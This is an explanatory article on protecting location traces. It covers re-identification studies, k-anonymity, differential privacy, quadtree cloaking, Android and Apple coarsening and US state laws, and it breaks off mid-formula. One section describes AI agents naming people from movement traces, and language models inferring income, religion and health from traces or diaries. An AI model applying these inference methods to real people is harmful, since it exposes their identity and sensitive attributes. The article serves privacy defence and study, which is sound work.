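# Protecting location data from AI inference, and whether the same guarantees work for text and photos

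## What location traces are and the main ways to protect them

A location trace is a time-ordered list of the places where a phone, a car or a travel card recorded one person or device. Planners use collections of traces to study traffic, and epidemiologists use them to follow diseases such as Ebola and COVID-19. Advertisers, data brokers and government agencies want them because they reveal where someone lives, whom they meet, where they worship and which doctor they see. Research on releasing location data without exposing the people in it goes back to the late 1990s and has produced a handful of techniques and two widely used definitions of privacy. Machine learning has since made it easy to draw conclusions from traces, and large AI models now draw similar conclusions from ordinary text and photographs. A newer question is whether protections designed for traces also work for text and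 photographs.

Here is an invented trace from a schoolteacher's phone on one Tuesday. Positions are in metres east and north of the city's main station.

| Time | Position (east, north) | What a map shows there |
|---|---|---|
| 07:42 | 3,120, 1,480 | a house on a residential street |
| 08:31 | 610, 240 | a secondary school |
| 16:10 | −1,250, 2,060 | a dialysis clinic |
| 20:35 | 2,700, 1,390 | a mosque |
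| 22:58 | 3,120, 1,480 | the same house |

The phone supplied only the times and positions. Anyone with a public map can fill in the right-hand column, because some positions fall on points of interest (mapped places with a known function, such as a clinic, mosque or bar).

### How phones produce traces and who sells them

Mobile networks produce location traces as a by-product of billing and routing. When a customer makes or receives a call or text message, the operator logs the customer's ID, the time and the antenna that handled it. These records are coarse, often to about a square kilometre, and have gaps whenever the phone is idle. Operators have still sold access to their customers' locations. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, in its effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for doing so, according to Techdirt's *location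 data* coverage.

Apps record position much more precisely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, points out that weather, navigation, coupon and "family safety" apps often ask for location access to run their main features. On Android, the precise permission gives an app a position accurate to about 160 feet (50 metres), and sometimes to 10 feet (3 metres). The approximate permission gives an area of about 1.2 square miles (3 square kilometres).

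Many apps also contain an advertising SDK (software development kit), which is code from an outside company that fills the app's ad space. Android has no separate location permission for SDKs, so the SDK gets any location access the user grants to the app. It can put the user's location into a bid request, the message that invites advertisers to compete for the ad space in an automated auction. One auction can send this request to thousands of companies. Location data brokers, firms that collect and resell movement records, have taken part in these auctions partly to obtain the requests.

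In *Developers*, an EFF investigation, Cohen and Budington (2026) found this happening in two Android apps: QR Scanner, with more than 50 million downloads, and GPS Speedometer, with more than 10 million. They ran the apps on a test phone and monitored the network traffic. Both apps sent precise coordinates to a domain of BidMachine, an advertising company whose documentation had stated that its SDK did not collect precise location. Neither app showed a notice or asked for consent first. After the EFF contacted BidMachine, the company corrected the documentation but did not change the default, and replied that app publishers are responsible for permissions and consent.

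App publishers may not know that their apps supply location data to brokers. After a 2025 hack of the broker Gravy Analytics exposed thousands of apps as possible sources of its data, many of the developers told journalists that they had no relationship with the company. Brokers also sell inferences about people as well as their coordinates. PhillyVoice's *Your phone knows you're at the doctor, and data brokers do, too* (2026) describes brokers who combine patients' phone locations with other data, infer the patients' medical conditions, and sell that information to companies that market unproven treatments.

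### Identity, whereabouts and attributes

The teacher might want to hide who she is, where she was, or what follows about her from where she was.

Her identity is safe if nobody can connect the device to her name. Linking a nameless record to a named person is called re-identification. Her whereabouts are a separate concern, since a restaurant finder she has logged into already has her name, but she may still want to hide her exact position from it. Her attributes are facts not recorded in the trace, here a kidney disease and a religion, and deducing them is called attribute inference. *Methods for Location Privacy* (Chatzikokolakis, ElSalamouny and colleagues, 2017) divides the threats in much the same way, into identification, tracking and profiling.

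A method can protect one of these and leave another exposed. Suppose a data release shows that twenty unnamed people, the teacher among them, were in the mosque at 20:35. Nobody can tell which of the twenty records is hers, but anyone who knows she is one of the twenty learns that she was in a mosque.

### Why removing names is not enough

The simplest protection is to delete the name and replace the phone's ID with a random code. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of protection methods, leaves out those that do only this, on the grounds that they have failed too often.

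The best-known evidence on location comes from a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues. As Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe it, the study used fifteen months of records from 1.5 million customers of one mobile operator, with times to the hour and places to the nearest antenna. The researchers drew a few random points from a randomly chosen trace and counted how many traces in the dataset contained all of them. In 95% of cases, four points matched only one trace. A colleague of the teacher knows that many points, and geotagged posts or check-ins could also supply them. Blurring the data helped little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still keep about four fifths of it.

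A unique trace still has no name on it until someone matches it with outside knowledge, and the 2013 test assumed that the outsider's points were correct and really in the data. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* recounts how the researcher John Krumm inferred drivers' home addresses from two months of traces and looked them up in a telephone directory, getting the right name for only 9 of 172 drivers. His attack was crude and started with no known sightings of anyone. Matching is easier with app data than with phone-network data. Rossi and colleagues, whose work Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also review, tried to match new GPS points with older traces of the same people. One point was enough for 90% of the traces in one dataset of daily routines and 96% in another. For San Francisco taxis, which share routes and ranks, two points were enough for only 60%.

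Critics also objected that 1.5 million people is a small dataset, and that more traces should match in a larger one. Khaled El Emam and colleagues estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested the objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), using three months of phone records from a million people. Four points singled out 98% of them. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and still singled out 93% of the full million. Applied to a sample of 200,000 from the same records, El Emam's method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the measured figure was about 70%.

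Farzanehfar and colleagues built a statistical model that reproduces the measured decline and extended it to a country-sized population of 60 million, where it estimates that four points single out 93% of people. Nobody has measured this figure, though it is often quoted without that caveat. Assuming that people's traces are independent draws from one distribution, they proved that the share is at least 22% with four points and 87% with five. Even 22% is far above the 5% re-identification risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data treats as acceptable.

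The share also depends on how people use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75% of the population in Shenzhen, and that more points raise that share to about 80% at most. Only 37% of mobile users there were frequent callers, compared with 80% in the United States, which probably partly explains why Shenzhen's share is lower.

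### Four families of technique

If the pattern of movement is itself the identifier, a data holder has to alter the places and times, or stop releasing individual records.

Coarsening replaces an exact position with a larger area and an exact time with a longer interval, so that the clinic at 16:10 becomes a one-kilometre square between 16:00 and 18:00. In 1999, Armstrong, Rushton and Zimmerman introduced the term "geographic masking" for altering map points so that readers cannot trace them to individuals. *Anonymous Usage of Location-Based Services Through Spatial and Temporal Cloaking* (Gruteser and Grunwald, 2003) describes a form of coarsening for live services.

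Adding noise to single points moves each reported position a random distance in a random direction, and the phone can do this before it sends anything. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) gave the method a formal guarantee, which limits how well anyone can use the reported position to tell two possible true locations apart. The protection weakens in proportion to the distance between those two locations.

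The data holder can publish noisy counts instead of individual records. These counts show how many people were in each area at each time, with a small random error added to every number. The theory dates from a 2006 conference paper, and *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) presents it in revised form.

A program generates synthetic traces from a model fitted to real ones. A related early example is OnTheMap, a US Census Bureau tool that shows commuting patterns. In 2008, its designers described how to generate the commuting data synthetically under a variant of differential privacy.

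### k-anonymity

Sweeney (2002), in *K-Anonymity*, gave the older of the two definitions. A release is k-anonymous if each person's record is indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 other people in it. Gruteser and Grunwald adapted this to location. They write a location record as three intervals, two for the sides of a rectangle and one for the time. The record is k-anonymous if at least k − 1 other people were also in that rectangle during that time. With k = 5, the teacher's 16:10 entry has to cover enough area or time to include four other people. An observer who knows nothing else then has a one in five chance of picking her out.

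This protection depends on the observer knowing nothing else. If the observer knows that the other four people were at work in the bakery next door, the rectangle protects nobody. More generally, Andrés and colleagues point out that no one can prove a system satisfies k-anonymity without assuming something about what the attacker already knows. Traces are harder to protect than single locations. The teacher may share each of five rectangles with four other people, but they are different people each time, and perhaps nobody else passed through all five.

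### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids assumptions about the attacker by putting the condition on the procedure that produces the release. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them also contains one extra person's data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

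The two datasets can swap roles in the inequality, so one person's presence in the data cannot make any output much more or much less likely. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives a stricter bound. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, at ε = 1 by 2.72, and at ε = 5 by 148. The bound holds whatever an attacker knows, and no later processing of the output can loosen it. A procedure must use randomness to satisfy the definition, unless it ignores the data altogether.

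The amount of randomness a result needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that adding or removing one person's data can change it. A count of people has a sensitivity of 1. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, is enough. Its density at y is (1/2λ)·e^(−|y|/λ), where the scale λ is the sensitivity divided by ε.

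Suppose that 40 people, including the teacher, were in the clinic's square between 16:00 and 17:00, and that the city publishes the count with ε = 0.5. The noise has a scale of 1/0.5 = 2, so the published number is within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. If the published number is 41, its probability density is 0.152 given a true count of 40, and 0.092 given a true count of 39 because the teacher stayed at home. The ratio is 1.65, or e^0.5, which is the maximum that ε = 0.5 allows. Someone who knew about the other 39 people and thought there was a 50% chance that she was there could be at most 62% sure after seeing the published number. The noise is the same size for any count, so an error of 6 hardly matters for a railway station with 4,000 people but makes the figure useless for a village street with three.

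Privacy budgets add up across releases about the same person. By the composition rule, procedures with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy differential privacy with budget ε₁ + ε₂. This holds even when separate organisations run them. If two hospitals with some of the same patients each publish statistics at ε, a patient of both is protected only at 2ε. For location data the sum grows quickly. If the city publishes the clinic square's count every hour for a day, at ε = 0.5 each time, a patient who stays overnight can be in all 24 counts. Her total budget is then 12, and the corresponding limit, e^12, is more than 160,000, which is so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

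## Decide what to hide, given what AI infers from raw traces

Hiding everything in a trace would take so much noise or blurring that the trace would be of little use. So a data holder has to decide which fact to keep secret, from whom, and what to assume that person already knows.

What to hide in the schoolteacher's Tuesday trace depends on who is looking at it. A stranger who buys the file from a broker doesn't know who she is and wants her name. An advertiser can already reach her phone through its advertising ID and doesn't need her name, but would pay to know that the phone's owner has kidney disease. A colleague knows her name, school and working hours, and wonders where she goes after work on Tuesdays. Removing her house from the trace makes it harder for the stranger to identify her, but does little against the colleague, who can find her trace by the school and then see the clinic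 visit. Removing the clinic stops the colleague and the advertiser, but the stranger can still look up her house.

A defender should first assume that an attacker knows a person's home and workplace, because neighbours, employers' websites and public directories all supply them. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge calculated how many US workers share the same pair. When both places were known to the census block, which in a city is often a single street block, the median group was one person, so the two blocks alone are enough to single out at least half of American workers. The median was 21 at the level of the census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand residents, and 34,980 at county level.

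*Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (Krumm, 2007) describes what the attacker has and does in a form that a data holder can copy. The attacker has about two weeks of GPS points from 172 unknown drivers, and each driver's points share a code. The GPS receivers are in the cars, not on the people. The attacker relies only on computation and never watches a house in person.

### From an unprotected trace to a name

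Krumm's drivers, who were Microsoft employees and their adult relatives, recorded their driving for at least two weeks, not the two months given in the survey quoted earlier. The best of four simple rules took the last stop of each day as home, and for half the drivers it came within 61 metres of the true address. Finding the driver's name from that address was much harder, and no rule produced more than the 9 correct names mentioned earlier, about 5%.

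Krumm thought the lookup was a large part of the problem. The directory listed only 33% of the drivers at their own address, and 13% lived in buildings with several homes, where a parked car does not reveal which flat the driver lives in. The service that turned coordinates into street addresses was so poor that its results placed the drivers at home only 1.2% of the time.

Maps and directories have improved since then, and a language model can search the rest of the web as well. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested how this changes the old attack. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to the use of their real home and work addresses. A program then generated three weeks of artificial positions around each person's addresses, with GPS error, gaps and invented leisure stops to imitate a real broker's file that the researchers had examined.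 The researchers gave these traces to AI agents, which are language models that run searches and act on the results without supervision. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to name each trace's owner from public sources. They used no fake profiles or other deception, and had no access to the participants' details.

The researchers also searched by hand to see who could be identified. They judged that 25 of the 43 people could be, that public sources could narrow 2 more to a household, and that the other 16 could not be identified.

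| What public sources allowed | Agents gave one name | Agents gave a household | Agents gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single name (25 people) | 18 | 2 | 5 |
| A household (2 people) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither (16 people) | 1 | 1 | 14 |

All 18 names in the first row were correct, which is 72% of the 25 identifiable people and 42% of the whole sample. The agents gave only one wrong name. In two of the five cases where they gave up on an identifiable person, they had found the right name but rejected it for lack of proof. An attacker who required less proof would have kept both names. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 in model fees on average, and all 43 ran within a day. Including the failed attempts, each correct name cost about $5.35.

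Twenty-one participants lived in single-household buildings and 22 in buildings with several households. The agents checked each home against the Swiss federal register of buildings. They could settle on one name for a single-family house, but usually only on a group of candidates for a small block, and a large block could end the search. The teacher's house likewise exposes her more than a flat in a tower block would. Thees and colleagues also found people easier to identify if they were listed in a public residential register, as 19 participants were, but they give no separate success rates for the register or for the type of building.

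Thees and colleagues call this a feasibility study, and its percentages are not reliable estimates for a broker's file of millions of devices. The sample is small and comes from Switzerland, which has a register of buildings that some countries lack. One program generated all the traces, and the researchers did not calibrate it statistically against real data. Real GPS points may be noisier, which would make the address harder to find, but real leisure stops would give the agents more to search for. The researchers ran each trace through the system once, so the variation between runs is unknown. No human analyst or conventional program attempted the same task.

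The paper compares its 72% with Krumm's 5%, but the two figures have different denominators. Among everyone in each sample, the rate is 42%, against Krumm's 5%. Among only the people a lookup could have found, it is 72%, against roughly 16% for Krumm, since the directory listed about 57 of his drivers. The gap is large either way. Without a common test, we can't tell how much of it is due to the agents and how much to nineteen years of people putting their names and jobs online.

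*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports such a test on film ratings that Netflix released without names. In the version with the sparsest data, agents identified 79.2% of people and a classical matching program identified 56.0%. If location data behave similarly, agents increase exposure considerably, but most of the exposure existed before them.

### From a trace to the next stop

People may also want to hide where they will be later in the day. Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a Shenzhen resident's stops from up to six previous days and from the current day until 14:00, then asked it to pick the next stop from 100 candidates. With all six days, it was right for 18.5% of the 1,000 people tested. A simple rule that ranked places by how often and how recently the person had visited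 them was right for 33%.

These percentages depend heavily on the wrong answers in the list. On a subset of 300 people, when the researchers replaced nearby places with popular ones, the model's score rose from 22% to 64% and overtook the rule's, which rose from 32% to 44%. In the main test, the model correctly predicted only 0.4% of first visits. Routine makes people predictable, so a place that someone visits every week needs more protection than one they visit once. Giving the model a person's age, gender, occupation and income did not detectably improve its predictions, so there is little reason to attach those details to a trace for this purpose.

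### Income, age, gender and education

Wang and colleagues also ran the inference in reverse, from movement to personal details. They reduced a week of movement for each of 5,000 residents to 18 measures of things like range, regularity and the variety of places visited. They then trained a conventional classifier, not a language model, to guess each detail.

They scored the guesses by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen person with above-median income a higher score than a randomly chosen person without. Blind guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

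The AUC was 0.708 for above-median income, but only 0.559 for being male, 0.555 for being 40 or older and 0.545 for white-collar work. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.708 means about 65% correct answers, compared with 50% for random guessing, and the other three mean 53% to 54%. An advertiser who buys audiences by the thousand can profit from 65% accuracy, but predictions this unreliable are a poor way to find out what one particular neighbour earns.

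The true exposure could be higher or lower than this. Eighteen summary figures discard most of what is in a trace, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a richer model might recover more. But the income labels came with the commercial data, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they were produced. If the supplier estimated income partly from where people live, the classifier is partly reproducing that estimate.

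Xie, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used language models for this task in *HiCoTraj*, with funding from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They turned each trace into a written diary of the week, with venue names, times and types of activity. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, then inferred the person's age, income and education from the diary, without any labelled examples. The table gives the share of 6,000 people whom each model put in the right category.

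| Attribute | Categories | Guessing evenly | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 25% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Income | 6 | 17% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| Education | 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 23.8% |

Guessing every category equally often is a low bar, because always naming the largest category would usually be more accurate. Xie and colleagues do not report how large the categories are. Averaged over the categories, their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and count both wrong guesses and missed cases, were between 0.12 and 0.33, which suggests that the models did badly on the rarer groups. The method's step-by-step reasoning hardly mattered. Leaving out either the first or the second of its three stages lowered the accuracy for income by less than half a percentage point.

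The data are a bigger problem. The abstract calls them real-world, but the 6,000 people come from a dataset that *NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024) describes as synthetic. In synthetic data, a model can recover only the links between movement and income that the designers built in. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to other studies of simulated travellers. HiCoTraj therefore shows that small models can pick up clues from a diary, but it is weak evidence of how exposed real people are. Larger models might also do much better.

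Real travel diaries suggest that exposure varies widely by attribute. In *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025) used three household surveys from the Seattle region, each with more than 5,000 people. The number of children in the household correlated with school runs and full cars, at up to about 0.5. Correlations for gender were below 0.08, similarly weak to those in Shenzhen. Traits are easier to infer from diaries than from raw traces because diaries state the purpose of each trip and who came along. Even so, Uğurel and colleagues describe the links between travel and personal traits as often weak, noisy and dependent on context.

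### Health, religion and politics

A trace can reveal an illness through a visit to a place that treats it, or through a change in how the person moves. Medical researchers have studied such changes in movement because they hope to use phones for diagnosis. *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* (Aalbers, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) followed 217 people in the Netherlands, about half of them with depression or anxiety, for up to 43 days. Of 46 measures of movement and app use, only the number of longer journeys was consistently informative, and people with symptoms made fewer of them. On people left out of the training data, this measure reached a median AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.51 for demographic details alone.

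Some studies of patients report better scores. The review *Using Digital Phenotyping to Discriminate Unipolar Depression and Bipolar Disorder* includes a 2022 study in which location data distinguished the two conditions with an AUC of 0.75. Another review, *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, cites a study that recognised depressive episodes with a median F1 of 0.857. But distinguishing between groups of patients, or between a patient's depressive episodes and other periods, is a different task from identifying ill people in the general population. The samples can also be very small. *Fourier Transform Analysis of GPS-Derived Mobility Patterns for Diagnosis and Mood Monitoring* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had 62 participants, only 15 of them healthy.

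A visit is a much stronger clue, and an attacker can interpret it with a map and no statistics. The attacker could still draw a false conclusion, because the teacher might work at the dialysis clinic or have been in the shop next door. *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer* (2019) introduced LPAuditor, a program that searched the location data of public tweets for clusters of positions near sensitive venues. In one group of users, it flagged 6,483 clusters. The content of the tweets confirmed only 438 of the venues, 375 related to health, 51 to religion and 12 to sex. Many of the rest may be real visits too, since few people tweet about a hospital appointment, but nobody knows how many.

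The evidence that actual traces reveal religion is close to anecdotal. *On (The Lack Of) Location Privacy in Crowdsourcing Applications* (2019) studied people who upload radiation readings to the volunteer project Safecast. It inferred that one contributor was a Scientologist and another a Freemason from the buildings they frequented, and confirmed both online.

Among recent studies, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI can infer people's beliefs. With the consent of 465 people in the US, the researchers' app collected contacts, calendar entries, ten photos and the phone's current position, but no location history. Language models drew conclusions from this data and selected five to show each person. Of the conclusions shown, 198 concerned medical conditions, 104 religion and 56 politics.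 Participants rated 48.8% of all the conclusions accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. Radway and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy rate for religion or politics. The overall rate also overstates how accurate the models' conclusions are in general, because the models chose which ones to show partly for their likely accuracy.

When the models relied on location, they often guessed from the neighbourhood. One correctly concluded that a participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many people in the area did. Another participant objected that the region was Democratic but they had no association with the party. Wrong assumptions about income accounted for a third of all the errors, and Radway and colleagues give the example of a model assuming that someone who lives in a rich area is rich. A model can make this kind of guess from a single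 position, without a location trace.

Research on politics and movement also lacks a success rate for inferring someone's own politics from a location trace, checked against what that person believes. *Experienced partisan segregation across patterns of mobility behavior in US cities* (2026) covers 11 metropolitan areas and millions of visits, but it measures a person's politics by the 2016 presidential vote in their home precinct, which describes the neighbours as much as the person.

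### Which secrets to protect first

Data holders should hide home and workplace first. An attacker can find both with simple rules, and can then learn the person's name if a directory or an employer's website lists it. Visits to clinics, places of worship and other places that are revealing in themselves should be hidden next. The empirical evidence on these visits is old and patchy, but the inference takes so few steps that data holders should not wait for better evidence.

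Income and the presence of children are worth hiding if the likely attacker works with large numbers of people, as advertisers and insurers do. In tests so far, AI has inferred gender, broad age group and type of job so weakly that hiding them hardly justifies making the data less accurate. The same is true of depression inferred from movement alone. That ranking could change with a strong current model given months of real traces, which none of these studies tested.

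Religion and politics are harder to place, because a lack of evidence that AI can infer them does not show that they are safe. A weekly stop at a mosque belongs with the sensitive visits whether or not a classifier can infer religion from it. Hiding the house number does not prevent guesses based on the neighbourhood, which work just as well with a blurred position as with an exact one.

The teacher's city, which wants to study commuting, might set two requirements. First, someone with the released file, a map and a web connection must not be able to name the owner of a trace. Second, someone who already knows where the teacher lives and works must not be able to learn that she went to the clinic or the mosque. The second requirement is stricter because it has to hold even after the attacker has found her trace.

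## Coarsen places and times

One way to work towards those two requirements is to coarsen the trace by replacing each position with an area. Researchers also call this spatial generalisation or cloaking. The hard part is choosing the area. A program can use squares of one fixed size, or vary the size according to how many people live nearby or are there at that moment.

### Cloaking with a quadtree

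Gruteser and Grunwald based the area on the people present at the time. In their design, phones and cars send exact positions to a trusted server. The server removes user IDs and network addresses and coarsens the position before forwarding the request to a service such as a map.

To choose the area, the server starts with the whole region it covers. It divides the region into four equal squares, keeps the one containing the person who made the request, and counts the people in it. It repeats this until the count falls below k, then uses the previous area. Programmers call this repeated division into four a quadtree.

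Suppose k = 5 and the server covers a square with 8 km sides centred on the main station. The schoolteacher opens a map app at the dialysis clinic at 16:10. The phone counts are invented.

| Side of the square around her | Phones in it | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 240 | divides it |
| 4 km | 61 | divides it |
| 2 km | 17 | divides it |
| 1 km | 7 | divides it |
| 500 m | 3 | goes back to the 1 km square |

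The map service receives the 1 km square, which contains the teacher and six other people.

The server can also keep the area small and blur the time instead. The operator fixes the size of the square, here 500 m, and the server holds the request until five different phones have been in it. If the fifth phone arrives at 16:19, the server sends the request then. It reports an interval that starts at a random time before the original request, say 16:04, and ends at 16:19. The service learns only that someone was in the square at some point in those 15 minutes. A delay like this doesn't harm traffic statistics, but it annoys someone waiting for a map.

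Gruteser and Grunwald tested the method with k = 5 on simulated traffic in four parts of Denver, each 2 km across. The median square was 30 m or 65 m wide in the two areas with mostly expressways, and 125 m or 250 m in the two with mostly smaller streets. The server could use 15 m squares with delays of under 30 seconds on the highways and about 70 seconds on the smaller streets. The squares held about ten vehicles on average, twice as many as necessary, because each step back makes the area four times larger.

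Real squares would probably be larger because the simulation treats every vehicle on the road as a user of the server. It also assumes an average speed of 36 km/h even on expressways, which puts more cars on each stretch of road than faster traffic would. The server is also a risk because it holds everyone's exact position. An attacker able to register fake vehicles could fill a square with them and make the server report an area that is too small, so Gruteser and Grunwald require each vehicle to have its own authentication key.

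### Android's grid and its replacement

A phone can coarsen its own position to a fixed grid without using a server or knowing where anyone else is. But the number of people in each cell varies enormously. A cell 2 km on a side has 20,000 residents in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, and 8 in countryside with 2 per square kilometre.

Android long used such a grid for apps with only the approximate location permission. In *Redefining Location Privacy*, Clifford and Rulhania (2026) announced that Android 17 would replace the fixed 2 km grid with areas that are larger where fewer people live. They explained that a 2 km square in a thinly populated region could contain only a handful of users.

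In the source code for the replacement, which Barman added to Android in *Coarse locations based on population density*, the phone still begins by shifting its position by a random offset that changes over time. It then reports the centre of a cell from S2, a system that divides the globe into cells that each split into four smaller ones. This is another quadtree, but the size of the cell depends on the area's population density, not on who is there at the time. According to Barman's *Add PopulationDensityProvider*, the density figures come from Google Play Services or the phone's manufacturer. The phone stores up to 20 cells. When it reaches a place that none of them covers, it uses a default size until the right one arrives, so the first position it reports from a remote village may be more or less blurred than intended.

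In cities the new system could be less private than the old one. A later version of the code, in a copy hosted by the e Foundation, allows cells as small as about 1.13 km on a side, which is less than a third of the area of a 2 km square. This limit doesn't show what sizes phones actually use. Clifford and Rulhania promise a more consistent level of privacy but do not give a minimum number of people per cell, so users cannot tell what k the system provides. It is also unclear when phones began using the system. Android Authority's *Android 16 fixes a big privacy flaw in its 'approximate' location setting* (2025) found the feature's code in Android 16 but could not confirm that it was active.

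None of this affects an app that has the precise permission, or an advertising SDK inside that app. Android 17 also adds a button that gives an app the exact position for one session, for tasks such as finding a nearby shop. This could reduce the number of apps with permanent access if developers adopt it. The mobile operator needs neither permission, because it knows which masts the phone connects to.

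### Apple's limit on mobile networks

Apple's *Limit precise location from cellular networks* describes a newer setting that withholds some of the information cellular networks use to locate a device. With the setting on, a network might be able to determine only the neighbourhood, not the street address. Apple does not give this precision as a distance. The setting does not change what apps receive through Location Services, and emergency responders still get the precise location during an emergency call.

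It is also available to few people so far. It works on the iPhone Air, 16e and 17e and the cellular version of the M5 iPad Pro, and only with certain operators. Customers of any operator in the European Union or the United Kingdom can turn it on, and some operators there have it on by default. Boost Mobile is the only US operator on Apple's list, leaving out AT&T and Verizon, which the telecoms regulator tried to fine for selling customers' locations.

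Someone who wants to coarsen everything would therefore need both kinds of setting, one for apps and one for the network.

### What US state laws count as precise

Many US privacy laws set a distance below which location data counts as precise. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions* uses a radius of 1,750 feet (533 metres) around the person. The law firm BCLP's *Precise geolocation recent trends and enforcement* gives the same radius for other states and 1,850 feet (564 metres) for California. Counsel Stack's copy of a California statute counts a location as precise if it is narrowed to an area no larger than a circle with that radius.

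| Area | Size in square kilometres |
|---|---|
| Median quadtree square, busiest Denver area (30 m wide) | 0.001 |
| Median quadtree square, quietest Denver area (250 m wide) | 0.06 |
| Circle with a radius of 1,750 feet | 0.89 |
| Circle with a radius of 1,850 feet | 1.00 |
| Smallest cell in Android's new code | 1.3 |
| Cell in Android's old grid | 4 |

All the median squares from Denver would legally count as precise, even though each contained at least five vehicles. The teacher's 1 km square is about 0.1% larger in area than California's circle. Both kinds of Android cell are larger than either circle, so a position from an app with only the approximate permission will usually not be legally precise.

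The distance matters because states have begun to ban the sale of precise location data. *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026) lists five: Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia. Oregon's ban took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Proskauer's *data sales* page. Virginia's took effect on 1 July and replaced a rule that had allowed companies to process such data with consent, according to Proskauer's *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data* (2026). The five states' other requirements differ, and the table follows the EFF's account of them.

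| State | Other limits on precise location data |
|---|---|
| Connecticut | Companies need consent, and their use of the data must be reasonably necessary for its purpose |
| Maryland | Collection and use must be strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested |
| New Jersey | Companies need consent |
| Oregon | None |
| Virginia | Limits on collection from known children only |

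Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* also lists Delaware among the states that ban or heavily restrict sales of some sensitive data, but doesn't specify which data Delaware covers. California still has no general ban. Its governor vetoed one in September 2026, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

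The bans have several gaps. In Virginia a "sale" is an exchange for money, so a company that trades location data for a service seems to be outside the ban. A company that coarsens the data beyond 1,750 feet before selling it is also outside the ban. Virginia's code classes data that reveals religious beliefs or a health diagnosis as sensitive at any resolution, but the new ban covers only precise location. None of the five laws expressly lets individuals sue a company that breaks it, which leaves enforcement to state officials.

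The five bans cover every kind of place, whereas California's A.B. 45 of 2025 restricts tracking only within 1,850 feet of family planning centres. The EFF objects that a broker can follow someone to the edge of such a zone and resume tracking when they leave, which makes the destination easy to guess.

### How coarse locations still reveal people

Hiding in a crowd fails if everyone in it shares the fact to be hidden, such as being at a mosque. The quadtree can make this worse because its squares can get smaller, and so more revealing, as a place fills up. Suppose 300 people are there for Friday prayers, each with a phone that reports to the server. The quadtree could keep dividing until the square was 31 metres wide and lay entirely inside the building. That square would easily satisfy k = 5 but still reveal that the teacher was at the mosque.

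Even a large cell can reveal where someone went if it contains only one likely destination. If a 2 km square has fields, a road and an addiction clinic in it, a phone that stays there for an hour is probably at the clinic. Enlarging a cell helps only if it adds other plausible destinations. The time of day can also rule places out. In a cell with a bar and nine offices, a phone there at midnight is probably at the bar.

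A series of cells can also single someone out, because the teacher may share each cell with different people. If nobody else in her 20:35 square was in the square around the clinic at 16:10, only she was in both squares. Gruteser and Grunwald's server sends requests without a user ID, which makes them harder to connect, but they note that repeated requests to an unpopular service from one neighbourhood probably come from one person. In a released trace, an attacker can connect all the positions because they carry the same code.

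Overlapping squares can also reveal where someone is from requests sent at the same time. Gruteser and Grunwald give an example in which four people send simultaneous requests with the same k. Three get neighbouring small squares, and the fourth gets a large square made up of those three and one more. The fourth person must be in the remaining small square, because the algorithm would have returned a small square if they were in any of the other three. The server could prevent this by tracking requests and blocking overlaps.

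Travel speed narrows down a person's location further. If a pedestrian reports two neighbouring 1 km cells three minutes apart, they must have been near the shared edge both times. Abul and Gokce (2025), in *Protecting Whereabouts and Whatabouts for Check-in Based Location-Based Services*, cite delaying or postdating some reports as the usual defence against this inference.

The most general problem is that patterns of movement remain distinctive when the individual positions are vague. The 1/10-power rule from de Montjoye and colleagues' 2013 study of phone records shows how little coarsening helps:

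U(r) ≈ U(1) · r^(−1/10)

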